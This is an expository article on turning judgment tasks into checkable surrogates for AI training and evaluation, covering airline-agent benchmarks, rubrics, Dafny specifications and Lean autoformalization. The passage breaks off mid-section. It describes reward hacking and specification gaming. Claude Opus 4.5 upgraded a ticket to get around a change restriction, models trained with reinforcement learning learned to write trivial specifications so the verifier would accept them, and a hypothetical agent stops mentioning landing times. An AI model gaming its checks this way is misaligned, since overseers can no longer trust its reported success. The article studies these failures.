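# Making judgment tasks checkable through formal specifications, simulators, rubrics and claim-by-claim verification

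## Turning a judgment into a check

Developers of AI systems need to know whether a system did its task properly, both to compare systems and to train them. Some tasks can be checked by a fixed procedure, such as a few lines of code that test whether a completed sudoku obeys the rules. Many useful tasks, such as giving advice, summarizing a text or writing a program, have no such procedure, so someone has to judge the quality of the result. When this is too expensive, developers often substitute a task that a machine can check. They write the requirements in formal logic, build a simulated world and test what happened in it, break the verdict into a list of criteria, or split a text into single claims and look each one up. The substitute rarely matches the original task exactly, and the mismatch can grow once a system is trained on it.

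The *goal* is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *judgment task* is a task whose result people can only assess by weighing it up, with no fixed procedure that settles the matter. Taste is one source of such tasks, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines its "non-verifiable" class by subjective criteria such as aesthetics and creativity. But many judgment tasks have little to do with taste. For example, most onlookers would agree on whether an airline clerk had changed a ticket well or badly, but they have no procedure that gives the right answer in every case.

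### Why the check has to be cheap

*Reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical score, the *reward*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely before the cycle repeats. People are too slow to do this scoring. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 records of AI systems at work, which took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per task. At that pace, one person would need 18,000 hours, roughly nine working years, to score 100,000 training attempts. Evaluation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The same researchers ran one 95-task test 23 times to see how much its score varied, and expert review of all those results would have taken about ten working weeks.

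Wei generalizes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claiming that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei's ideal task has an objective truth, a check that takes seconds, many checks running at once, little noise, and a score that ranks good solutions above merely acceptable ones. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a reinforcement learning environment. If Wei is even roughly right, anyone who wants to train a system on a judgment task has a strong reason to make that task easier to verify.

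The quickest way to automate the scoring is a *judge model*, a language model used to judge whether an output meets a criterion or is good overall. It is much cheaper than an expert, but its overall verdict is still a judgment and may change on a second run.

A *conversion* goes further and replaces the judgment task with one whose result a fixed procedure can check. The checkable task or score that stands in for the goal is the *surrogate*. Whatever applies it is the *checker*, which may be a proof checker, a test, a simulator's score, or a model ruling on one criterion. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) is an unusually pure example. No program can verify the quality of a summary, so the method turns summarising into a game in which players try to spot a "spy". The environment picks the spy, so it can check every guess exactly.

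A checker makes a *false accept* when it passes a result that doesn't meet the goal, and a *false reject* when it fails a result that does. It can make both errors even when it applies its surrogate for the goal perfectly.

### One changed flight, four checks

The following case is invented, but its fare rules come from a real test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In that test, AI agents (language models that can act by calling software tools) served customers under a short airline policy written for the purpose.

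Ruth Adler has an economy ticket from Boston to Denver on Friday. Her family dinner has moved to Thursday evening, so she asks the airline's AI agent to put her on a Thursday flight that lands by 5 p.m., for at most $150 extra. Two Thursday flights have seats. One lands at 3:10 p.m. and costs $120 more than her ticket, and the other, at 8:40 p.m., costs $60 more. Her booking also includes a request for a wheelchair at the gate. A good clerk would offer the 3:10 flight, state the price, wait for her to agree, make the change and carry over the wheelchair request. The task is to judge whether the agent did as well.

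**(a) Fare rules as logical conditions.** Under the policy, passengers cannot change basic economy flights, and other passengers can change flights but must keep the origin, destination and trip type. As a condition on the booking database:

*For every change c to the flights of a reservation r: cabin(r) ≠ basic economy, and r has the same origin, destination and trip type before and after c.*

A program can evaluate this before each change and block any that would break it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, built such a system for an airline test descended from Yao's. A model drafted the formulas, the researchers corrected them by hand over a few hours, and they ended up with 24. (Whether a formula means the same as the English rule is the question of faithfulness, a difficulty in its own right.)

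Suppose the agent tells Ruth that Thursday is full and does nothing else. The condition covers every change, so it holds when there are none. The checker passes the agent, and Ruth misses the dinner. Results from He and colleagues show a milder version of this gap. With their system in place, no agent broke any rules on the airline tasks, but the agents completed only 60 to 88 percent of them, depending on the underlying model.

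Conditions on the database also miss what happens in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that most of the requirements it drew from the airline rules are procedural, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed after seeing a full summary. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit with a simulated booking assistant. They could write 16 of its 20 rules as exact checks on the log and database, but used a judge model during training for the other four, including explicit confirmation.

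**(b) A simulated customer and a test of the final state.** A second language model plays Ruth, following written instructions that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the booking database with the one final state that the test's author marked as correct. Yao and colleagues compute the reward as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is either 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the database matches exactly. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, which the program checks by searching for exact strings. For Ruth, the database must show the 3:10 flight and the messages must contain "120".

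Suppose the agent books the 3:10 flight at once and then reports that it has charged her $120. Both factors of the reward are 1, but Ruth had meant to weigh the $120 against skipping the dinner and never got the chance. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but is not sufficient, since an agent might act without the customer's confirmation. Performance in the simulator also differs from performance in reality (the sim-to-real gap), because real customers do not behave quite like the model that plays them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this difference in behavior on τ-bench's own tasks.

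**(c) A rubric.** A *rubric* is a list of separate, usually weighted criteria that replaces one overall verdict. A judge model decides yes or no on each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria that were met. The passing score might be 8 points out of 10, for example.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Books a Thursday flight that lands by 5 p.m. | 4 |
| States the extra cost before charging it | 2 |
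| Waits for a clear yes before changing the booking | 2 |
| Keeps to the fare rules | 1 |
| Is brief and courteous | 1 |

This agent does everything on the list and scores 10. But the change also deletes the wheelchair request, which the rubric doesn't cover, and Ruth lands in Denver with nobody to meet her. Badly chosen weights can also let a failure through. With a pass mark of 6, an agent could book the 8:40 flight and still pass with its points for price, consent, rules and manners.

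**(d) Statements against records.** This checker splits the agent's messages into single claims and looks each one up in the records. The agent writes that a Thursday flight to Denver has a seat, that it costs $60 more than Ruth's ticket, and that her checked bag travels free. These claims are all true, but the agent doesn't mention that the flight lands at 8:40 or that there is an earlier one. Ruth has already given her deadline, so she assumes the agent took it into account and says yes.

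### When the checker fails good work

All four invented cases are false accepts, but real checkers also produce plenty of false rejects. Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the official verdicts on 112 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with their experts' verdicts. The verdicts differed on 11 tasks, with eight false rejects and three false accepts. In one false accept, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the state marked as correct was also an unchanged database. In one false reject, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker required "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

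The answer key had many ordinary errors like the $1,628. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks kept only 26 of the original 50 and dropped the rest for faults such as wrong keys, keys that contradict the policy, and ambiguous descriptions. Sierra, which made the tests, has since published its own corrections.

Other verdicts are disputed because the model found a solution the test did not account for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants different flights, and the correct response under the test is to refuse. The policy lets any passenger change cabin, even in basic economy, so the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights. The checker marked this as a failure. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around an intended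 constraint could count as *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the goal the reward was meant to measure.

Whether this was a false reject depends on what the airline wants, which the policy text does not settle. An airline that sells cheap tickets because they are inflexible would want the refusal, while one that is glad to collect the upgrade fare would not. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies seven of 50 airline tasks where the written rules support more than one defensible action. Of the three models Cao compared, GPT-5 did best on the remaining tasks but dropped the most on these seven, where its success rate was 32 percentage points lower. In the next release, τ³-bench, the maintainers kept the policy's wording unchanged but settled two tasks that depend on the upgrade clause in opposite ways. In one, the simulated customer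 asks for the upgrade and the agent should provide it. In the other, the customer refuses any upgrade and the agent should decline the change.

Changing the policy looks like the better repair. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped using the workaround once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. A human clerk could have asked a supervisor, but whoever writes an exact-match test has to pick the answer in advance. If the goal was never settled, the test writer settles it, perhaps without noticing.

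### Loss on the first day, drift afterwards

*Conversion loss* is the part of the goal that the surrogate leaves out from the start. Ruth's wheelchair is an example. Sometimes the designers know what they are leaving out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, describes a customer who wants an agent that handles bookings "the way a good human agent would", but its score depends on the final database and the required facts. A judge model also rates policy compliance, but that rating has zero weight.

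*Drift* is a gap between surrogate and goal that widens later, because a system optimises against the surrogate or because the world or the goal changes. Suppose Ruth's airline trains its agent with check (d) as the reward. Each extra statement could be wrong, so the agent learns to make fewer, and it stops mentioning landing times, which it used to include nearly always. The checker and the loss written into it have not changed, but far more customers now end up on the wrong flight. Drift can also happen without any training. If the airline starts to allow changes to basic economy tickets, the old formula in check (a) will block changes that customers are entitled to.

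Mishra and colleagues designed their reward to guard against the first kind of drift. They trained one model to pose as a customer and provoke another into breaking rules. They warn that simply counting violations would teach the customer model to trigger the detector as often as it can, so their reward gives full credit the first time a rule is broken in a conversation, half the second time, and nothing after that.

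The two gaps need different remedies. A careful reader can often spot conversion loss by comparing the surrogate with what a good clerk does, and can fix it by, for example, adding a line about wheelchairs. Drift happens as optimisation moves the checker's verdicts away from the goal, and people can detect it only by continuing to compare the two as the system changes.

### Better judges and tasks that were checkable all along

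A developer who uses a stronger judge model, averages three of them or hires an expert improves the judgment but doesn't turn it into a check, because the question is still whether the agent served Ruth well. To turn it into a check, the developer has to replace that question with a different one, such as whether the database matches a given state.

Rubrics only partly turn a judgment into a check, because someone still has to judge whether a criterion such as "brief and courteous" is met. A rubric fixes the list of criteria, their weights and how they are added up, and these have to stay the same from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times. On every run, a model writes new criteria for each task and a judge model then applies them. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. Some of that spread comes from the agent, which also behaved differently from run to run.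 Even so, having a model rewrite the list every time is closer to using a judge model with an extra step than to turning the judgment into a check.

A task that is already checkable needs no surrogate. The rules of sudoku define the whole goal, so a correct grid can't fail in some other way. An answer key for a competition mathematics problem, one of Wei's examples, makes checking faster without changing what counts as success. Wei also imagines a diet of bison and broccoli, whose benefits would take years to establish. Evidence would still settle the question, so this is a slow check rather than a judgment task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to grouping all hard-to-verify tasks together, and compares the split between easy and hard to verify with a split of all birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on the post expects tasks that are hard to verify only because checking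 takes a lot of time or resources to be automated much sooner than the others.

Whether tests check software directly or serve as a surrogate for its quality depends on the software. For a programming exercise that asks for a sorted list, a thorough set of tests covers nearly everything the exercise's author wants, so running them checks the solution directly. For an airline's booking system, the tests are a surrogate, because passengers need things from it that nobody thought to test.

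## Formal specifications and what a proof establishes

The fare rules in Ruth Adler's case were a small *specification*, a precise statement in a formal language of what a program or proof must achieve. The checker in that case tested one booking change at a time. For ordinary software, a tool called a *verifier* can often prove, before a program runs, that it will meet its specification on every allowed input.

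### From a program to a proof

Most specifications of code have two parts. A *precondition* states what must be true of the input before the program runs, and a *postcondition* states what must be true of the output afterwards. Together they work like a contract: if the caller supplies a suitable input, the program has to deliver a suitable output. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. This Dafny program returns the largest number in a list of integers:

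```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |a| is the length of the list, a[k] is the number at position k (counting from 0), and ==> means "implies". The program starts with the first number as its candidate, then goes through the list and replaces the candidate whenever it finds a larger number.

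Nobody can run this on every list, so the verifier reasons about the loop using *invariants*, conditions that hold before the loop starts and again after each pass. As Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Dafny translates the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. For the second invariant, which states that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers, the argument goes like this:

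1. Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is a[0], so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds before some pass. If a[i] is larger than m, the program replaces m with a[i], which also exceeds all the earlier numbers. Otherwise m stays as it is. Either way, m is now at least as large as the first i + 1 numbers.
3. The loop ends when i equals the length of the list. At that point the invariant is the same statement as the first postcondition.

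Further formulas express that the other invariants hold, that the loop stops, and that every list access stays inside the list. The solver proves a formula by showing that no values could make it false.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, write down exactly what this establishes. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. A program M meets the specification (P, Q) if, for every input x that satisfies P, M finishes and Q(x, M(x)) is true. A test runs the program on one list, say [5, 3, 7], and looks at the answer, so a thousand tests cover a thousand lists. The proof covers every non-empty list of integers. But it contains nothing about the English request "return the largest number", because Dafny never had access to it. (It also depends on parts that it does not itself cover, such as the verifier.)

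A failed proof is much less informative. If the programmer deletes the second invariant, the program runs exactly as before, but Dafny can no longer prove the first postcondition. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) gives examples of model-written code that Dafny couldn't verify as written, even though the specifications were correct. So a verifier sometimes rejects correct code even when the specification is perfect.

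### Four postconditions for one list

The program above has a good specification. The table shows what happens with worse ones that keep the same precondition, for the input [5, 3, 7].

| Postcondition | Answers it accepts | A wrong program that verifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any integer | Always return −40 |
| m ≥ 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | Always return 0 |
| m ≥ every number in the list | 7, 8, 9 and so on | Return the largest number plus one |
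| m ≥ every number in the list, and m is in the list | 7 | None |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks that the program finishes and stays within the bounds of the list, so "verified" is accurate, but Dafny has not checked that the program finds the largest number.

The condition m ≥ 0 is a wrong specification for the maximum m of a list. It accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7], where the maximum is 7, and rejects −3, the correct answer for [−5, −3]. Dafny would therefore verify a program that always returns 0 and reject a correct one.

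A specification for the maximum of a list must require that the answer come from the list and be at least as large as every element. The second requirement is easy to mistake for a full definition, and *SpecRL* (2026) shows a Dafny method called Max with only that postcondition. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap for sorting in *claimcheck*. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

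Only the correct answer can satisfy the last row. Suppose m and n both satisfy it. Since n is in the list, n ≤ m, and since m is in the list, m ≤ n, so m = n.

### How specifications go wrong

A specification can fail in several ways, and each has its own symptom.

| Fault | Meaning | Example for the list maximum | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | No input satisfies the precondition | Require a length both above 0 and below 0 | Everything verifies, even the postcondition "false" |
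| Too weak | It accepts some wrong output | Upper bound only | Someone can break the program and it still verifies |
| Too strong | It rejects some right output | m ≥ 0, when the list may hold negative numbers | A correct program fails to verify |
| Contradictory | Some allowed input has no acceptable output | Allow the empty list, but require m to be in it | No program verifies |

A specification that is too weak leads to false accepts, and one that is too strong leads to false rejects. The false accepts are more dangerous because nobody sees an error message. (Usage varies: Erfan and colleagues, for instance, apply "vacuous verification" to any proof against a trivial specification, including ones that the table lists as too weak.)

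Preconditions can be faulty too. If the list program required a sorted list, the proof would be valid but would cover only sorted lists. A precondition that omits a guarantee about the input can make even a correct program impossible to prove. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes this happening in a rectangle problem, where two models omitted the guarantee that all but at most one of the rectangles share a common point.

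Silva and colleagues built a tool that automatically looks for weak specifications. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the altered versions that Dafny still verifies, and runs them alongside the original. If the outputs differ on some allowed input, the specification permits more than one behaviour. To show that a specification permits only one, the tool has Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must return the same output.

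One of their examples is a program that computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. The tool replaced the program with "return 0", and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The specification comes from the benchmark VeriEquivBench, which had labelled it strong. Of the 359 specifications with that label in the benchmark's single-method files, 252 accepted more than one output.

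It is useful for a specification to accept exactly one output for each input, but such a specification can still be wrong. For example, "return the smallest number" has one answer for every list, but it is the wrong specification if the task is to return the largest. Silva and colleagues found a specification in their data that allowed only one behaviour, which did not match the task description. Conversely, if the task is to return the position of the largest number, then for [7, 3, 7] both 0 and 2 are right. A good specification should accept both, but the tool would classify it as weak.

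### "Verified but Vacuous"

A verifier's acceptance rate therefore means little until someone examines the specifications. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) examined them for a published method in which a language model writes a Dafny program that is later translated into Python. They reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and made ten attempts at each.

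Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one tied to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of exercises, the share with such a postcondition was 2.7 and 2.3 percent. A likely cause is the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method. The example has a program without a postcondition, followed by sample cases that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

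Most of these programs worked, and 92.6 percent of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. But the tests provided the evidence that they worked, and the proofs added little.

The 1.9 percent figure comes from a syntactic test, so it does not measure the share of programs with a meaningful proof. A program counts as tied if at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file. The full specification of the list maximum, written directly into the program as above, would fail this test, while a postcondition that names an always-true predicate would pass. The 94.7 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because a program with no postcondition has no proof about its answer.

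Vempaty and colleagues also have their own pipeline, which enforces the tie and produces programs in Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48 percent) failed tests hidden from the model, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82 percent) on another. The failures could come from a bad specification or from faults in the translation to Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The researchers didn't separate these causes.

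Of the 1,316 verified samples that passed the hidden tests on the second benchmark, only 535 (41 percent) also passed a check of the specification itself. The other 59 percent had specifications that failed the check, even though their programs passed the tests.

### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

That check comes from Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems with specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust. A postcondition is a statement about an input and an output, so a tool can often turn it into a small program that takes both and returns true or false. The procedure is:

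1. Run a program known to be correct on many valid inputs, and save each input with its output. These are the positive cases.
2. Produce wrong outputs for the same inputs, by having a model write subtly flawed programs, making mechanical changes to the correct program, and altering correct outputs directly. These are the negative cases.
3. Run the postcondition on all of them. If it rejects a positive case it is too strong, and if it accepts a negative case it is too weak.

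For the list maximum, the positive case of [5, 3, 7] with 7 doesn't distinguish the four postconditions in the earlier table, because all of them accept it. The negative case of [5, 3, 7] with 0 shows that m ≥ 0 is too weak, because that condition accepts 0. The upper bound rejects 0, and only a wrong answer that is too large, such as 8, reveals that it lacks a membership requirement. How well the check works depends on which wrong answers it includes, which is why Xie and colleagues generated so many, with a median of 2,610 per problem.

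It found 60 incomplete postconditions in a benchmark whose specifications human experts also review by hand. One was for a problem asking for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. A human reader who knows what a position in a list is would probably not think to rule out such a silly answer.

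Some specifications can't be run in this way, for example because they refer to "every integer" without limit. Xie and colleagues' tool converted 85 percent of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) later restated 1,007 of the benchmark's specifications for a different verifier and could confirm only 658 with tests. For the other 349 they relied on AI review, some of it by sampling, which found no errors.

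(The literature disagrees on names here. Xie and colleagues call a specification "complete" if it rejects all wrong answers, while *Verus-SpecGym* uses "soundness" for that property in postconditions.)

### Specifications written by models

Until recently, finding the proof was the hardest step. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct program and its specification, its first attempt at a proof succeeded on 13.82 percent of problems. Serbanuta and colleagues gave the same task to agents running Claude Opus 5.5, which could revise their work and used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems from the 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. For short programs, at least, proofs are now cheap once someone has written the specification.

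Models are worse at writing specifications than at writing code. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 produced a correct program from the English description for 97.51 percent of problems but a correct specification for only 57.16 percent. *Verus-SpecGym* shows typical mistakes that make specifications too weak or too strong. For a task requiring pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, GPT-5.3-Codex only required that the two numbers not both be even, which wrongly allows 3 and 6. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an overcomplicated condition that rejected correct solutions.

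Whether specifications are more often too loose or too strict seems to depend on the setting. In *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, mostly from 2025, write specifications as short Python functions, and tested them on right and wrong behaviour. For single functions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications tended to be too loose. They accepted all the valid cases 88.1 percent of the time but rejected all the invalid ones only 52.8 percent of the time. For bugs in large code repositories, the figures were 30.8 and 53.0 percent, and the more common failure was rejecting valid behaviour. The best pass rates on both criteria were 47.0 percent for functions and 20.2 percent for repositories. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that a specification gets harder to write as the code around it grows.

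A different problem appears when the model writing the specification can see the program to be checked. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. For 903 wrong programs, each model wrote a specification that the study classed as faithful only about a quarter of the time.

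In some of the other cases the wrong program verified, usually because the specification described what the faulty program did. Wang and colleagues call these specifications "misled" and counted 111 of them across the three models, compared with 74 that were too weak. Suppose the program for the list maximum starts with m = 0 instead of m = a[0], so it returns 0 for [−5, −3]. A model that works from this code might write that m is the largest of 0 and the numbers in the list. This specification accepts only one answer for each list, but the program still verifies because the specification includes the same bug.

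The quarter is probably an underestimate. Wang and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning, and their test-based classification could not settle many of the more complex specifications and counted those as failures. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact rate. On correct programs, models that saw only the code wrote specifications that verified more often (23 percent) than models that also saw the requirement (18 percent), because a specification that restates the code is easy to prove. Ranking specification writers by how often their specifications verify will therefore favour those that copy the code.

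One way to catch a bad specification without running it is to compare it with the English requirement. Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, so that the requirement can't influence the translation. A second model then compares the two texts. On Dafny specifications, this method averaged 93.1 percent accuracy across faithful and faulty examples, against 84.0 percent for a single model that saw the requirement and the specification together. The single model reached 88.9 percent when given the same hints about what to look for, and across several judge models the method's advantage shrank as the judge got stronger. All 182 faulty examples in the Dafny set pass the verifier, so the comparison can catch errors that a proof can't. But it still relies on a model's judgment, which the formal specification was meant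 to replace.

Training makes the weakness of a bare verifier much worse. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to write specifications for existing programs, and at first rewarded them when the code compiled and Dafny accepted it. The acceptance rate rose, while the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling. The models learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove and write trivial conditions instead. This is drift in the sense defined earlier, because the verifier was as reliable at the end of training as at the start.

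Yan and colleagues repaired the reward by adding a comparison with the reference specification. Write P and Q for the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the model's. The model earns the extra reward only if Dafny can prove both of these:

- P ⇒ P′, so that the model's specification covers at least the same inputs.
- P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q), so that on those inputs its postcondition guarantees at least as much.

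If the reference is the full specification of the list maximum, a model that writes only the upper bound gets no extra reward, because an upper bound does not imply that the result is in the list. With this reward, the quality stopped falling, though the acceptance rate dropped slightly. But the reward needs a reference specification for every training program. Yan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the references, and if one contains only the upper bound, a model that writes the same thing gets the full reward.

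## Translating informal statements into formal ones

Yan and colleagues' repaired reward needed a trusted reference for every program. Similarly, mathematicians who want to use a proof checker need a formal version of each theorem, because theorems are written in English with some notation and proof checkers accept only formal language. *Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language such as Lean, now usually by a language model.

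When a model translates a proof into Lean, Lean checks every step, so barring bugs in the proof checker, a mistranslated step either fails or happens to be valid anyway. When a model translates the statement of the theorem, Lean checks only that it is well formed, for instance that it doesn't add a number to a set. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the English.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about positive whole numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a translation with a mistake: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts this as a well-formed statement. The mistake would surface soon, because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistranslation that is true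 and easier to prove than the original is harder to notice.

### The lemma that was too easy

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, January 2026) describes such a case from a project that Terence Tao was helping to run, which formalizes results around the prime number theorem. GitHub Copilot translated an inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, proved it very quickly. But several divisions in the Lean version turned out to be whole-number divisions, which discard the remainder. This made 3/2 equal 1, so the term n^(3/2) became n^1. For n = 100, the lemma contained 100 where Tao meant 1,000.

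Tao attributed the error to reviewing the formula carelessly, since it had passed Lean's checks and "looked" right. Tao also thought a human formalizer might have wondered why the lemma was so easy, while an automated tool might not.

The damage was small, and Tao expected that the project would have found the error anyway. Somebody would eventually have tried to use the lemma in a larger proof and found that it lacked the inequality needed there. Every intermediate statement is tested by later use in this way, but the final theorem is not, because no later proof depends on it. A person who wants to know what a huge formal proof establishes can therefore skip the lemmas and read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

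When Anthropic's model Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

### Whether anyone can prove a translation right

*Faithfulness* is the property of a formal statement that it means the same as the informal one it translates. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, argue that no program can test for it directly, because an English sentence gets its meaning from mathematicians' unwritten conventions and a formal one from the rules of its language. The argument goes like this:

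1. A formal proof can only relate formal statements to each other.
2. To prove that a formal statement F matches an English sentence N, someone must therefore first write N in the formal language.
3. Doing that is itself a translation, and its faithfulness is just as uncertain as F's.

If an expert has written a reference statement T, Lean can check a proof that a candidate formal statement F holds exactly when T does. The expert has to check T against the English only once and can then test any number of candidates against it. But the proof only shows that F and T are equivalent. Whether F matches the English still depends on the expert's judgment that T does, and such judgments are sometimes wrong.

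*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, a widely used set of theorems with reference translations. A linear algebra textbook states a theorem for vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, a convention it set on an earlier page. ProofNet's reference covers only the complex numbers, and the experts behind a corrected edition of ProofNet later judged it unfaithful. Checking candidates against the old reference would have meant rejecting a correct translation and accepting one with the same mistake.

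The reply also has a logical problem. Once two statements both have proofs, each trivially implies the other, because a true statement follows from anything. In this sense "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful test must accept only short proofs that lead directly from one statement to the other. Mohammad and Sheikh's test allows 30 seconds and a few automatic proof methods per implication. By their estimate, this misses about 7 percent of the implications it should find, which causes some false rejects.

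Mohammad and Sheikh's own definition avoids relying on a single reference. They imagine the whole range of formal statements I that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N, with a probability attached to each, and call F ε-faithful if

Pr[F ⇔ I is provable] ≥ 1 − ε.

This allows for the fact that good mathematicians formalize the same sentence in different ways. But the phrase "would accept" makes the definition depend on human judgment, and nobody ever writes out the full range of acceptable formalizations. So I think the original argument holds in a limited form. If one formal statement is faithful, a proof can show that another is too, but somebody has to check the first one by reading it.

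### How often models get the meaning wrong

Many evaluations used to count a translation as good if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how much this overstates the share of faithful translations. Eight systems translated 227 university-level statements, and a translation passed if it compiled and two judge models from different families both found it faithful. The researchers' own agent, which could use tools such as Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but only 57.7 percent passed. Human reviewers then read all of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. Of the 29.5-percentage-point gap, they attributed 23.8 points to real errors and the rest to faithful translations that the judges had wrongly rejected.

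Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its three tools switched on and off. Access to Lean's error messages produced most of the gain in compilation, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning. This is to be expected, because when an error message shows that a formula is badly formed, the model can fix it by dropping a condition or replacing a difficult definition with a dummy. *Sage* (2026) notes that compiler diagnostics detect neither change.

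The newest models do much better on university-level statements. The GPT-5.2 judge accepted one-shot GPT-5.2's translations of 21 percent of the statements, compared with 83 percent each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review of the 54 rejected translations from these two newer models found real errors in only four, so the judge now makes more mistakes than the translators.

Systems do worse on harder mathematics. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can formally state and prove 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level, many with several conclusions. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with extra Lean tools, produced output that compiled for 61.8 percent of the theorems. Only 11.2 percent of its outputs stated the intended theorem, so more than four in five of the proofs that compiled did not prove it.

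*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tests translation on statements from 103 graduate textbooks, where a statement often relies on definitions from many pages earlier. No system translated more than 9.8 percent of the theorems, examples and exercises correctly. Kimina 7B's translations compiled most often (27.3 percent), but it was one of the worst translators, with only 2.3 percent correct. ReForm 8B's compiled less often (19.0 percent) but had the best score for correctness. These were fairly small models, and neither Han and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the figures are weak evidence of the best results possible today.

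### Five ways to test a translation

The easiest way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into English, as Amster and colleagues did with Dafny specifications. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, point out that translating back can hide the error. In the case of Tao's lemma, a model that sees n^(3/2) in the code could easily write "n to the power three halves", which is what Tao wanted but not what the code meant.

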